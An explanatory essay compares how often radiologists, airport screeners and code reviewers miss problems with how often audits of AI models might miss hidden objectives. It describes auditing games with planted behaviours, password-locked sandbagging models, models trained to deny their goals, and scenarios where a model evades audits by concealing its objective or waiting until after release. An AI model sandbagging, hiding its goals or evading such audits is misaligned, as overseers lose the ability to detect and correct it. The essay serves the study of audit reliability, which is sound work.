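# How often expert inspectors miss what they are looking for, and what that suggests about audits of AI models

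## What a miss rate measures and what an interpretability audit looks for

The miss rate of an inspection is the share of real problems that the inspector fails to report. Researchers have measured it for radiologists looking for tumours, airport screeners looking for weapons in luggage, and programmers checking a colleague's code for faults. They either gave inspectors cases with known answers or returned to old cases once the answers had come out. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now have auditors search each new model before release for goals that its makers never intended. Nobody has measured how often these audits miss such goals outside staged tests, but the miss rates in older fields offer one way to guess.

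### Counting misses and false alarms

Take an invented inspector who sees 1,000 cases, 50 of which contain a problem.

| | Problem present | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector reports a problem | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Inspector reports nothing | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The inspector overlooks 10 of the 50 problems, a miss rate (or false-negative rate) of 20%. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the inspector reports, here 80%, and always equals one minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the inspector wrongly flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain a problem, here 5%. It is not used to calculate the miss rate, but it affects how reassuring a clean report should be.

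Miss rates, error rates and false-positive rates have different denominators, and published figures do not always keep them apart. If 50 of 1,000 cases have a problem, an inspector who passes all 1,000 has an error rate of only 5% but misses every problem. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) puts the everyday error rate of radiologists at 3–5% of the studies they report on. Those studies include normal scans, so the miss rate could be much higher. Brady also repeats a false-positive figure of up to 61% for screening mammography without giving its denominator. It could be a share of normal mammograms, of recalls, or of women over years of screening, and these would be very different findings.

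Signal detection theory describes the tradeoff between misses and false alarms. Engineers developed it for radar, and psychologists, notably John Swets, applied it to human perception and later to medical diagnosis. In the theory, every case arouses some degree of suspicion in the inspector. Cases with a problem tend to arouse more than sound cases do, but the two ranges overlap, so a harmless shadow sometimes looks worse than a small tumour. The inspector sets a threshold of suspicion and reports every case above it. The results then depend on how well the inspector can tell the two kinds of case apart and on where the threshold is set.

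The usual measure of the inspector's ability is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average suspicion that problem cases arouse and the average that sound cases arouse, in standard deviations. If both spreads are bell curves of equal width,

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve: z of 50% is 0, z of 80% is 0.84 and z of 10% is −1.28. The inspector in the table therefore has a d′ of 2.12. Suppose the same person grows stricter about what deserves a report, and false alarms fall from 10% to 1%. With d′ unchanged, the miss rate climbs from 20% to 58%. If the person relaxes instead and flags 30% of sound cases, the miss rate drops to about 5.5%. A sentry in wartime challenges more shadows than in peacetime, with the same eyes.

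To judge an inspector, we need to know how often they flag sound cases as well as how often they miss problems, because an inspector who flags everything misses nothing. Two inspectors may each miss 20% of problems, but if one flags 10% of sound cases and the other flags half of them, the first has a d′ of 2.12 and the second 0.84, where a higher d′ means the inspector is better at telling problems from sound cases.

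### Where the right answers come from

Calculating any of these rates requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what was there. The inspector's own reports cannot provide it, because a missed problem looks the same in them as a sound case. Researchers get ground truth from later events, a better test, or problems they plant themselves, and each source distorts the count differently.

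The easiest way to find misses is to use later events. When a patient turns out to have cancer, researchers can pull last year's scan from the archive and check whether the tumour was already visible. But the people who look again often know the outcome, which makes them more likely to see signs of it. Brady cites a 1993 review of earlier mammograms from women later found to have breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know the outcome saw signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms, while those who knew saw signs in 75%. This effect, called hindsight bias, can nearly double the number of apparent misses. The method can also undercount misses, because some problems never come to light.

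A better test, such as a tissue sample or an autopsy, avoids the wait. At the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, researchers compared the diagnoses of 100 patients who died in intensive care with their autopsy results. In 16 of them, the autopsy found a major condition that, if known, might have changed the treatment and prolonged the patient's life. But autopsies cover only patients who died. Biopsies are selective too, because doctors mostly order them when a scan already looks suspicious, so patients whose tumours the radiologist overlooked seldom get one. The better test can also be wrong, as Brady remarks of colonoscopy, the supposed gold standard for checking X-rays of the bowel. When the better test is another expert's opinion, the result is a rate of disagreement. Three experienced radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital re-read 60 abdominal scans without seeing the original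 reports. They differed seriously from their colleagues' readings in 26% of cases and from their own earlier readings in 32%.

Planting problems solves most of this, because the testers know exactly how many there are. An official can walk through a checkpoint with a dummy weapon, for example, or a researcher can insert bugs into a program. But planted problems may not resemble natural ones, inspectors may know they are being tested, and planted problems are usually far more common in a test than real ones are at work. Research on lie detection gives some idea of how much the source of the correct answers can matter. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis of software that judges from people's words whether they are lying, found that reported accuracy was about 5.7 percentage points higher where the ground truth could not be verified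 than where it was clear and verifiable. One possible reason is that experimenters who assign some people to lie get a cleaner split between lies and truth than exists in ordinary life. The studies compared also differ in other ways, so the 5.7 points are a rough guide.

### What the auditors are looking for

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues and does not reveal when asked. A model can have one because developers do not write its goals directly. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, and more than one goal can produce output that scores well. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists several ways a model might acquire an unwanted goal. Training may directly reward the wrong thing, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. An outsider may tamper with the training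 data. In the most worrying case, the model behaves well during training in order to keep a different goal.

To study such goals, researchers have to create them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to withhold information from users who might harm animals. Another is to give only praise to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally, and a third is to slightly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. The team then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours when questioned.

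These are behaviours, and it is harder to tell whether an objective lies behind them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare a poker player who bluffs with an opossum that plays dead. The player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes, whereas the opossum acts by reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to change the circumstances in many small ways and see whether the model's behaviour depends on what its audience believes or only on a cue. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think the field lacks examples of model behaviour that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception.

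How widely the objective operates matters as much as what it is. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which one unwanted aim affects most of what the model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only on certain inputs. A coherent aim gives the auditor many chances to catch it, unless the model is careful. A context-dependent aim may not show up in almost any conversation, because the model really does behave well in nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore treats its audits as weaker evidence against context-dependent misalignment and relies more on trial use inside the company and on monitoring.

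### What an interpretability audit does

An interpretability audit investigates a model for unwanted goals by examining its internal workings, usually together with its behaviour and training data. The internal workings are activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. People cannot read activations directly, so auditors use tools to interpret them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into separate features, many of which a person can label (for example, "criticism of government"). A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise one pattern, such as the activations that accompany a dishonest answer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary sentences. Anthropic used oracles, autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which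 map how features influence one another, in assessing Claude Opus 4.6.

Translations of a model's activations into words can mislead. One method that researchers describe on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, trains a pair of networks, one to put an activation into words and the other to rebuild the activation from those words. This training does not directly reward explanations for being true, so the researchers checked their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 in other ways. They varied the prompts, used other interpretability tools and searched the training data for examples that could have taught the model what the explanation described.

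Auditors also interview the model, using only its inputs and outputs. Such methods are called black-box, while white-box methods read or change the model's activations. Besides asking questions, an auditor can write the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue, or have it write the user's side of a conversation, where it may reveal things it has learned to withhold in its own replies. Software can run far more of these conversations than a person could by hand. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes tools that Anthropic built for its Claude 4 assessment, including an AI agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a light version of Anthropic's usual audit and generated about 2,100 conversations from some 700 starting instructions.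 One researcher then had two hours to review the results for five models. He read the conversations the software had scored as most worrying and estimated the probability that each model was a saboteur.

All of these activities involve forming and testing hypotheses. In one run that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, an autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of regulation. The investigator, an AI agent, then asked the model about AI policy until its bias against regulating AI in particular was clear. In another run, the features related to the input formats of programming contests, which were directly relevant to that model's habit of faking solutions to impossible coding problems. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles instead. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easy but picking the right one from a very large number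 is hard. An auditor who has seen the evidence can therefore still fail to identify the objective, and this counts as a miss.

"Human-led" also needs some qualification, since people set the questions but read only a small part of the material. Outside researchers investigated OpenAI after the July 2026 security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had six days on site and so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes this investigation and the four outside assessors that OpenAI has since named. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability and expects "deep access" to OpenAI's internal models, but nobody has defined that phrase. In many cases OpenAI can choose which staff the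 assessors talk to.

### Auditing games, and the misses nobody counts

An auditing game is a planted-item test for audits, in which one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. A model that researchers have deliberately given a known fault is called a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one such game. Sandbagging means that a model hides its true ability on a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, which showed that it had the ability. The other models did not sandbag, but the red team could give them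 odd habits, such as switching languages or using many double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to investigate, and 80 more in a second phase in which it could also train the models. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagging model and at 50% or less for every other model, with evidence that a referee found clear.

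The rule about sound models makes this a test of both misses and false alarms. AuditBench gives no false alarm rate, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. Its miss rate is for an investigating agent that can accuse very readily, since the agent succeeds if any one of its ten final guesses is right.

Games have other limits as evidence about real audits. People cannot play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the reveal. That is part of the reason Sheshadri and colleagues used software as the investigator, which they could run 16 times on each model with each set of tools. Taylor and colleagues had ten models and one blue team over two games, which they say is too little to estimate a detection rate. It is also unclear whether planted faults are easier or harder to find than accidental ones, and the answer may differ between models. Sheshadri and colleagues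 note that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make the fault easier to find than one that developed diffusely in ordinary training. Taylor and colleagues suspect that a fault planted by a red team may be harder to find than an accidental one.

In a real audit, no red team can reveal afterwards what the auditors should have found. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* names this as one of the two main difficulties of such audits, along with the hours of human work they take. No equivalent of a biopsy exists to settle what a model's goals are, and later events help only if a hidden objective eventually shows up in the model's behavior. Anthropic argues that if its earlier models had been steadily pursuing dangerous goals, warning signs would have appeared in use, and it treats their absence as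 evidence that the models were not doing so. But it concedes that a model might decide it could not risk discovery, and then do nothing, or do only things that go unnoticed for many months after release. In that case, the model's good record would not be sufficient evidence. Anthropic considers such behavior very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

Even when later events expose a miss, the miss rate usually remains unknown. Before training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic screened the training environments for flaws that would reward the model for cheating. The screening found many, and staff fixed them. Worrying behaviour during training later showed that the screening had missed some. Anthropic has not put a number on how well the screening works, which would require knowing how many flawed environments there were.

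## Three views on what human miss rates say about audits

On the transfer view, the miss rates of radiologists, airport screeners and code reviewers are a fair starting estimate for audits. On the task-specific view, they are weak evidence about audits, because each rate depends on the task it was measured on. On the adversary view, they are too low as estimates for audits, because a model may conceal its objective. Researchers who study vision and those who study AI audits seldom write about each other's subjects, so each view is partly a reconstruction from arguments made for other purposes.

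### The transfer view

Trained people in all three fields miss a large share of what is there. The causes could be unrelated, such as grainy images, long queues and tired programmers, but Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, give a reason to suspect a common one. They study errors in which someone looks at a plainly visible thing, such as a typo, a cyclist at a junction or a tumour on a scan, and fails to report it. They trace these errors to how attention normally works.

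In their model, the eyes take in more objects at each glance than the brain can identify, so attention selects a few. For each selected object, the brain gathers evidence for several possibilities at once (a nodule, a blood vessel, something odd) until one reaches a threshold. If none does so soon enough, attention moves on. A separate timer ends the search when nothing has turned up for long enough. A searcher can therefore miss a target because attention never selected it, because attention left it too soon, or because the search ended early. Attention also favours whatever resembles the expected target, so a radiologist looking for small white nodules may overlook things that look different. Searchers judge all this poorly because people usually feel that they have seen more of a scene than they have.

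Beginners make the same kinds of error as experts. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, review the tendency to miss a further abnormality after finding a first. Radiologists have studied this tendency in their own work for more than 50 years. Undergraduates searching for the letter T among Ls also miss further targets after finding one, and Adamo and colleagues conclude that the likely cause is a general limit on how people search, rather than anything specific to X-rays or radiologists.

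Both papers are about vision, and the argument extending them to audits is a reconstruction. Like someone searching an image, an auditor faces more material than anyone can examine, selects some of it, spends a limited time on each piece and eventually stops. The target also makes the search harder, because an unwanted goal is a category and nobody has a full list of its members. In one experiment that Wolfe and colleagues describe, people searched arrays of photographs for three particular things (this shoe, this bell, this drink) and for three categories (any animal, any fruit, any game). They missed many more of the category targets, although every photograph was easy to identify.

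On the transfer view, if people with years of practice and a well-defined target still miss a large share of what they look for, we should not assume that an untested audit does better. Supporters of this view can use human miss rates as a starting estimate for audits and revise it as evidence about audits comes in, so they need not believe that audits will turn out to have the same miss rate as mammography.

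### The task-specific view

A miss rate describes people doing a particular task under particular conditions, and it rises when the same inspector requires more evidence before reporting something. How much evidence an inspector should require depends on the harm a false alarm does. A radiologist who flags every shadow sends healthy people for biopsies, and a screener who opens every bag stops the queue. An auditor's mistaken suspicion may lead only to a few more days of testing, so an auditor can report suspicions on much weaker evidence.

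Misses that look alike can also have different causes. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023), a reply to Wolfe and colleagues, gives the example of a driver who fails to respond to a motorcyclist. The driver may never have looked close enough to make out the motorcycle, may have looked straight at it but needed more evidence before accepting that it was there, or may have seen it and forgotten it a few glances later. High-visibility clothing might help in the first case, training people to report on weaker evidence in the second, and deliberate rehearsal in the third. In experiments by Nartker and colleagues, people who said they had noticed nothing unusual still did better than chance when asked which side the unexpected object had been on or what colour it was. Some of their misses came from reluctance to report a faint impression.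 *Normal blindness* also allows for several points of failure, so the dispute is mainly over how much a shared model can explain.

The personal traits associated with misses also differ by type of miss. According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, people who do poorly on vigilance tests are more likely to miss a second target, whereas standard tests of mental ability hardly predict who will notice an unexpected object. Even the same kind of error can have different causes in the laboratory and the clinic. Adamo and colleagues report that in simple displays of letters, searchers never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. Radiologists usually do look at the abnormality they miss but fail to recognise it. If the causes differ between letter displays and X-rays, there is little reason to expect a human miss rate to hold for audits of language models. This inference is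 again a reconstruction, since Nartker and colleagues argue for different remedies and do not discuss audits.

Auditors also have resources that a radiologist with a pile of scans lacks. They may have days, colleagues and software, and they can put the same question to a model a thousand times. How much this helps depends on whether misses are random. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, distinguish stochastic errors, which happen by chance and may not recur on a second look, from deterministic errors, which happen every time a given target appears in a given place in a given scene. Let *s* be the share of problems that no auditor would find with the available tools, and *r* the chance that a single audit misses any one of the rest. If audits fail independently on those remaining problems, the share still missing after *n* audits is

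*s* + (1 − *s*)*rⁿ*.

Suppose one audit misses 30% of hidden objectives. If all the misses are random, *s* is zero, and three audits together miss about 3%. If 20% of the objectives are beyond the auditors' reach, *r* is 12.5%, and three audits still miss about 20%, even though a single audit misses 30% in both cases.

One way to shrink *s* is to combine methods that fail for different reasons. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes about half a dozen largely independent checks, including interpretability, conversations in which the model does not play the assistant, and monitoring after release. The essay argues that none of these is reliable enough alone, but that together they should catch potentially catastrophic misalignment in early systems with roughly the abilities of a human expert. Counting missed tumours can't confirm or refute this prediction, because it is about audits.

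On the task-specific view, only direct tests of audits can show how often they miss problems. When Anthropic introduced its audits to the public, it asked how anyone would know that they worked, and answered with an auditing game that Sam Marks and his colleagues ran with several teams. On this view, an untested audit has an unknown miss rate, which could be 5% or 95%.

### The adversary view

Airport screeners differ from the other two groups because smugglers choose what to conceal and where, whereas tumours are not hidden on purpose and most bugs are accidents. *How Not to Red Team*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes covert tests in which American government auditors got weapons and fake explosives past checkpoints in nearly every attempt. The official in charge told Congress that the testers had no specialised background or training. A skilled smuggler would presumably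 do at least as well.

A model may be better placed than a smuggler to avoid detection. Its makers, or someone who tampers with its training, may teach it to deny its objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with their test models. It may also learn what its examiners want. Anthropic compares the problem to that of King Lear, who judged his daughters by their professions of love, and worries about systems that understand how people grade them and how to game the tests.

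A model's faults can become hidden without the model trying to hide them. When an audit finds a fault, developers change the training and try again until a model passes. That model may be sound, or it may have a fault that the audits cannot detect. Each round therefore selects slightly for models that evade the checks, as Anthropic concedes in its bowling essay. The author thinks that developers with excellent versions of all the checks might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three checks, a handful of rounds could let a dangerous model through.

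*Deep Deceptiveness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a developer who trains a model against every hint of deception. As the model gets better at exploiting useful facts in general, it also exploits the fact that deceiving people serves its ends. It can do so by combining ordinary mental steps, none of which looks deceptive on its own, so an auditor who inspected each step would find nothing to report. The argument is conceptual and rests on an invented story, so it shows one way an audit could miss a model's objective, but not how common that would be.

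*Putting up Bumpers* replies that to evade every check, a model would have to plan harm without any sign of it in its activations or written reasoning, even while examiners altered its inputs and internal states. It would also have to tell real opportunities from the many artificial ones testers had prepared. The author thinks systems of about human ability couldn't do this, but expects that assumption to weaken once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety. None of these writers compares models with radiologists, so the claim that ordinary miss rates are a minimum for audits is also a reconstruction.

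### Where the evidence could decide

Evidence on six points can distinguish the three views: the base miss rate, the effect of a first finding, misses of unexpected targets, misses of hidden targets, the complexity of the object inspected, and the results of direct tests.

All three views are compatible with high miss rates, so how much the rates vary is more useful for choosing between them. If radiologists, screeners and code reviewers miss similar shares despite their different training, tools and deadlines, a common human limit becomes more plausible, which supports the transfer view. Rates that vary widely with the time available or with how researchers chose the cases would support the task-specific view. Code review is the closest comparison, because reviewers, like auditors, work with text and can run the thing they are inspecting. If reviewers with ample time miss little, that would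 suggest that auditors can also miss less than radiologists do.

If finding one fault makes auditors more likely to miss others, as happens with images, that would favour the transfer view. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had people look for faults that a researcher had deliberately put into experiments on AI. In one experiment, four of five auditors fully identified one serious fault, but none identified either of the other two. This could be satisfaction of search, but the other faults might have been just as hard to find alone. Adamo and colleagues explain that a proper test needs the same target with and without a second one. For audits, that would mean two versions of a model, one with a single planted objective and one with that objective and another. If auditors found the shared objective equally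 often in both, that would support the task-specific view. If they found it much less often in the second version, that would also matter to the adversary view, since a conspicuous minor fault could then serve as a decoy.

An auditor looking for flattery may overlook a very different kind of goal. If experts reliably notice unexpected things that matter in their own field, expertise offers some protection and the laboratory results apply less to auditors. If experts miss such things about as often as beginners do, the transfer view is stronger, and it would be stronger still if telling inspectors to watch for anything unusual made little difference.

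To test the adversary view, it would be useful to compare the same inspectors' results with and without concealment. A large rise in misses, even when the people hiding things are unskilled, would favour that view. The matching experiment on AI would give two models the same objective and train only one to hide it. Treutlein and colleagues identified all three of their saboteurs, but they had not trained them to evade an audit and list that as future work. If auditors did equally well on the model trained to hide its objective, the adversary view would be much weaker, at least for models of similar ability.

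Whether a model's complexity makes audits harder depends on what an objective looks like inside it. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* considers whether an intention might have a simple internal counterpart. Some models, for example, have a "refusal direction", a pattern in the activations that reliably makes them decline a request. If hidden objectives work like that, a tool could look for the pattern directly, and an audit might do far better than human vision, as the task-specific view allows. If an objective is instead spread over many innocent-looking steps, auditors could miss more than radiologists do, even if the model makes no effort to hide it.

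If direct tests of audits found miss rates close to the human ones, that would support the transfer view. Rates that depended heavily on the auditors' tools and access would support the task-specific view, and rates that were higher than in other fields and rose as models got better at concealment would support the adversary view. The early results are mixed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the ability of audits to detect misalignment as an assumption that needs testing. It notes that several of Marks's teams found the planted objective but relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without those samples failed. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors had AI assistance and the full record of each experiment but still missed most of the faults. Even after several people had audited each experiment, nearly half of the faults remained entirely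 unidentified, about twice as many as if the misses had been independent. But those auditors had 90 minutes per experiment and inspected research records rather than a model's activations, so on a strict task-specific view even this result is weak evidence about interpretability audits.

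## How often radiologists miss what is visible

Leo Henry Garland, a California radiologist, began publishing counts of his profession's errors in 1949. *Human Factors Drive Radiology Error Rates*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that he found experienced radiologists missed important findings on about 30% of the chest films that showed disease. They wrongly reported disease on only 2% of the films that showed none. A friend of Garland's, a professor of radiology, hoped he would drop the subject because the results were so bad for morale.

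Together the two rates give a d′ of about 2.6, so these readers could tell diseased films from sound ones quite well. According to signal detection theory, they missed so many because they wanted strong evidence before reporting anything. The theory predicts that if they had accepted false alarms on 10% of sound films, they would have missed about 10% of diseased ones.

Later researchers have continued to find rates close to Garland's. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, put the error rate at about 33% of abnormal studies and see no improvement in seven decades, despite CT and MRI. They blame how the profession selects and trains radiologists. Sharper images may also have made fainter abnormalities visible, giving today's radiologists a harder task than Garland's readers had.

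### Why the same radiologist can be wrong 4% and 30% of the time

Radiologists often quote a much smaller figure. Leonard Berlin, an American radiologist whose work Brady summarises, puts the error rate in daily practice at 3–5% and the rate in retrospective studies at about 30%. These are shares of different totals. Suppose a department reads 1,000 studies, 100 of them abnormal, and its radiologists miss 30 of those. The misses are 3% of all readings and 30% of the abnormal ones. At Garland's false alarm rate of 2%, the 900 sound studies would add 18 mistakes and bring the total to 4.8%. In general, if *p* is the share of studies that are abnormal, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

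error rate = *pm* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

A 30% miss rate and a 5% error rate can both be right only if at most one study in six is abnormal, or fewer if some of the errors are false alarms. That is plausible for screening, where nearly everyone is healthy, but less plausible for hospital scans, because many of the patients have a known disease. Either hospital radiologists miss well under 30% of abnormalities, or the daily error counts leave out many of their misses.

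Error rates from daily practice are probably somewhat too low, and those from retrospective studies somewhat too high. Daily rates come largely from peer review, in which one radiologist checks another's report. When more than 250 radiologists tried out Radpeer, an American peer-review scheme, reviewers found errors in 3–3.5% of some 20,000 readings. But a reviewer who overlooks the same tumour as the first reader records no error. In retrospective studies, researchers often pick hard cases or patients whose diagnosis came late. Waite and colleagues give a range of 13–90% for studies in academic hospitals, depending on the conditions of the experiment and the definition of an error.

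The retrospective miss rate is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what a clean report on a patient or a language model may have overlooked.

### What each study counted

Even among abnormal cases, miss rates range from about 6% to 40%, and much of the spread comes from differences in study design. *Radiologic Errors in Patients With Lung Cancer* (Forrest and Friedman, 1981) and *Miss rate of lung cancer on the chest radiograph in clinical practice* (Quekel et al., 1999) used earlier chest films of patients with a known cancer. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual range for mammography. The CT screening figures come from Pearson's *Most interval lung cancers missed at NLST screening*, a report on the US National Lung Screening Trial. Brady lists two studies of the barium enema, an X-ray of the bowel taken after the patient receives a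 contrast liquid.

| Source | Share missed | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Forrest and Friedman, as Brady summarises them | 40% | Lung cancers, on earlier films of patients diagnosed later |
| Barium enema studies | 30% | Visible bowel lesions, for the average reader |
| Quekel et al. | 19% | Lung cancers that appeared as a nodule on a chest film |
| Hollingworth and colleagues | 10–20% | Breast cancers, including some that no reader could have seen |
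| Pearson | About 6% (calculated) | Lung cancers that CT screening found, plus visible ones that surfaced between screenings |

Forrest and Friedman estimate that radiologists miss or misdiagnose 20–50% of detectable malignant lesions. Longo (1999), in *The Miss Rate of Lung Cancer in Chest Radiograph Interpretation*, found published estimates from 25% to 90% and noted that the studies differed in design and in what they counted. One counted solitary nodules rather than proven cancers. The top of the range also depends on how far back the reviewers look. Brady lists a screening study in which 90% of lung cancers were visible in retrospect on earlier films, in one case 53 months before. A patient with many films has many chances to show an early trace, so this 90% is not the chance that a radiologist misses a tumour on a given film.

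Quekel et al. had complete sets of chest films for 396 of 495 patients at a Dutch community hospital with lung cancer confirmed by a tissue sample. In 259 of the 396, the cancer appeared as a nodule, a rounded spot. Three radiologists reviewed the films and agreed that their colleagues had missed a detectable tumour in 49 of these 259 patients. The missed tumours had a median diameter of 16 mm, compared with 40 mm for the detected ones. Other structures in the chest overlapped 71% of the missed tumours but only 2% of the detected ones.

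These percentages imply that about 39 of the 259 tumours had something lying over them, and that radiologists missed about 35 of those, or nine in ten. They missed only about 14 of the other 220, or 6%. The reviewers may have looked harder for an overlying structure when they had a miss to explain, which would exaggerate the contrast. Still, the 19% average combines two very different situations, so a change in the mix of tumours would change the miss rate even if the radiologists were just as skilled. Likewise, the miss rate of audits for hidden objectives in language models probably depends heavily on which objectives the models happen to have.

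Patients whose tumours were missed were diagnosed after a median delay of 472 days, compared with 29 days for patients whose tumours were detected. In 21 of the 49 missed cases, the cancer advanced from stage T1 to T2 during the delay.

Hollingworth and colleagues note that the false-negative rate in mammography has barely changed since the early 1990s, despite much better equipment. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of 10–30%. Some of these cancers were hidden in dense tissue or too small to show at the time, but the paper reports that nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible on the earlier images when somebody looks back. If the false-negative rate is 10–20% and half of the missed cancers were visible, radiologists overlook a visible sign in about 5–10% of breast cancers.

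The headline CT figure can mislead in the opposite direction because it covers only a small group of cancers. Gierada and colleagues, whose work Pearson describes, reviewed the scans of 44 people whose lung cancer surfaced between screenings. In 40 of them, an abnormality met the trial's own criteria for a positive result, so radiologists had missed most of the cancers in this group. Screening had found 649 other cancers, and the 40 make up just under 6% of the combined total. That percentage understates the miss rate, because any cancer that radiologists overlooked one year and caught the next counts among the 649.

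### Looking back with the answer in hand

All studies that return to old images have to deal with hindsight bias. *Previous Mammograms in Patients With Impalpable Breast Carcinoma* (Harvey et al., 1993) examined 152 earlier mammograms of women whose cancers were too small or too deep for a doctor to feel. The share in which readers saw signs of cancer rose from 41% to 75% once they knew the outcome. Neither percentage is an ordinary miss rate, because the study could not include women whose cancer a radiologist had caught at the earlier visit.

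Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues (2024), in *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, set out a Bayesian model of reading that helps explain the gap. In the model, the plausibility of cancer given the image depends on two things: how well the image fits cancer, and how likely cancer was before anyone looked. In symbols,

p(cancer | image) ∝ p(image | cancer) × p(cancer).

In a hypothetical example, 6 in 1,000 women screened have a detectable cancer, and a certain faint shadow is five times as common in breasts with cancer as in healthy ones. A woman with the shadow then has about a 3% chance of cancer. A radiologist who called back every such woman would alarm about 97 healthy women for every 3 with cancer, and so may reasonably decide not to call them back. A reviewer who knows that a tumour later grew at that spot is almost certain from the start that the shadow was cancer, so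 it looks like the tumour's first trace.

To correct for this, researchers can have the reviewers look at comparison cases too. When Gierada and colleagues did so, 40 of 44 scans (91%) from people with interval cancers met the criteria for a positive result, but so did 17 of 44 comparison scans. Without the comparison, a reader would have taken the whole 91% as a measure of carelessness. AuntMinnie's *Misses on mammo range from typical to nonspecific findings* covers a review of breast cancers from a dozen institutions, in which an expert compared current and earlier mammograms side by side and could see 286 of 493 cancers (58%) on the earlier images. A cancer that was visible in this sense did not necessarily warrant action at the time. Five radiologists read the earlier mammograms without knowing the outcome, and for 172 of the 286 cancers most of them would not have called the woman back.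 In 137 of those 172 cases, the only findings at the spot were subtle and nonspecific, and most looked normal or benign.

Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which held that a radiologist can review an X-ray with proper care and still fail to perceive something that is obvious in retrospect. Jurors find this hard to accept once an expert has pointed to the spot. Anyone who investigates how an audit missed a model's hidden objective will have the same difficulty, because a few odd answers among thousands will look like plain warnings once the objective is known.

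### Whether the eye ever reached the tumour

When a radiologist misses a visible tumour, the written report does not show whether they looked at it. Eye tracking can show this by recording where the radiologist's gaze rests and for how long. Researchers, who know where the tumour is, add up the time spent on it. Waite and colleagues explain that researchers then sort misses into three kinds. In a search error, the gaze never rests on the tumour. In a recognition error, it rests there too briefly for the radiologist to take in the tumour's features. Researchers set the minimum time needed at 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the type of scan. In a decision error, the gaze rests there long enough, but the radiologist dismisses what they see.

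The method's weakness is that its time limit is a convention. The same 800-millisecond gaze counts as a recognition error under one limit and a decision error under another. The method still provides the best evidence on the question. Adamo and colleagues report that radiologists usually do look at the abnormalities they miss, which is evidence against the idea that they miss tumours because they do not look everywhere. Teachers often tell students to inspect a chest film in a fixed order so that they cover all of it. Waite and colleagues describe a study in which students trained this way looked at more of each image than untrained students but interpreted the films no better.

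A more familiar classification has only two kinds of error. A perceptual error means that the radiologist failed to identify the abnormality, and a cognitive error means that they identified it but misjudged what it was. Brady gives 60–80% for perceptual errors and 20–40% for cognitive ones. The perceptual share includes tumours that the radiologist looked at, because hospitals do not track radiologists' eyes in daily work and, as Waite and colleagues point out, people in practice call every omission perceptual. If a reader studies a tumour for two seconds, dismisses it as a blood vessel and leaves it out of the report, the error counts as perceptual. The balance also differs between kinds of scan. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, say that in some kinds, cognitive errors are the larger group and reach 74%.

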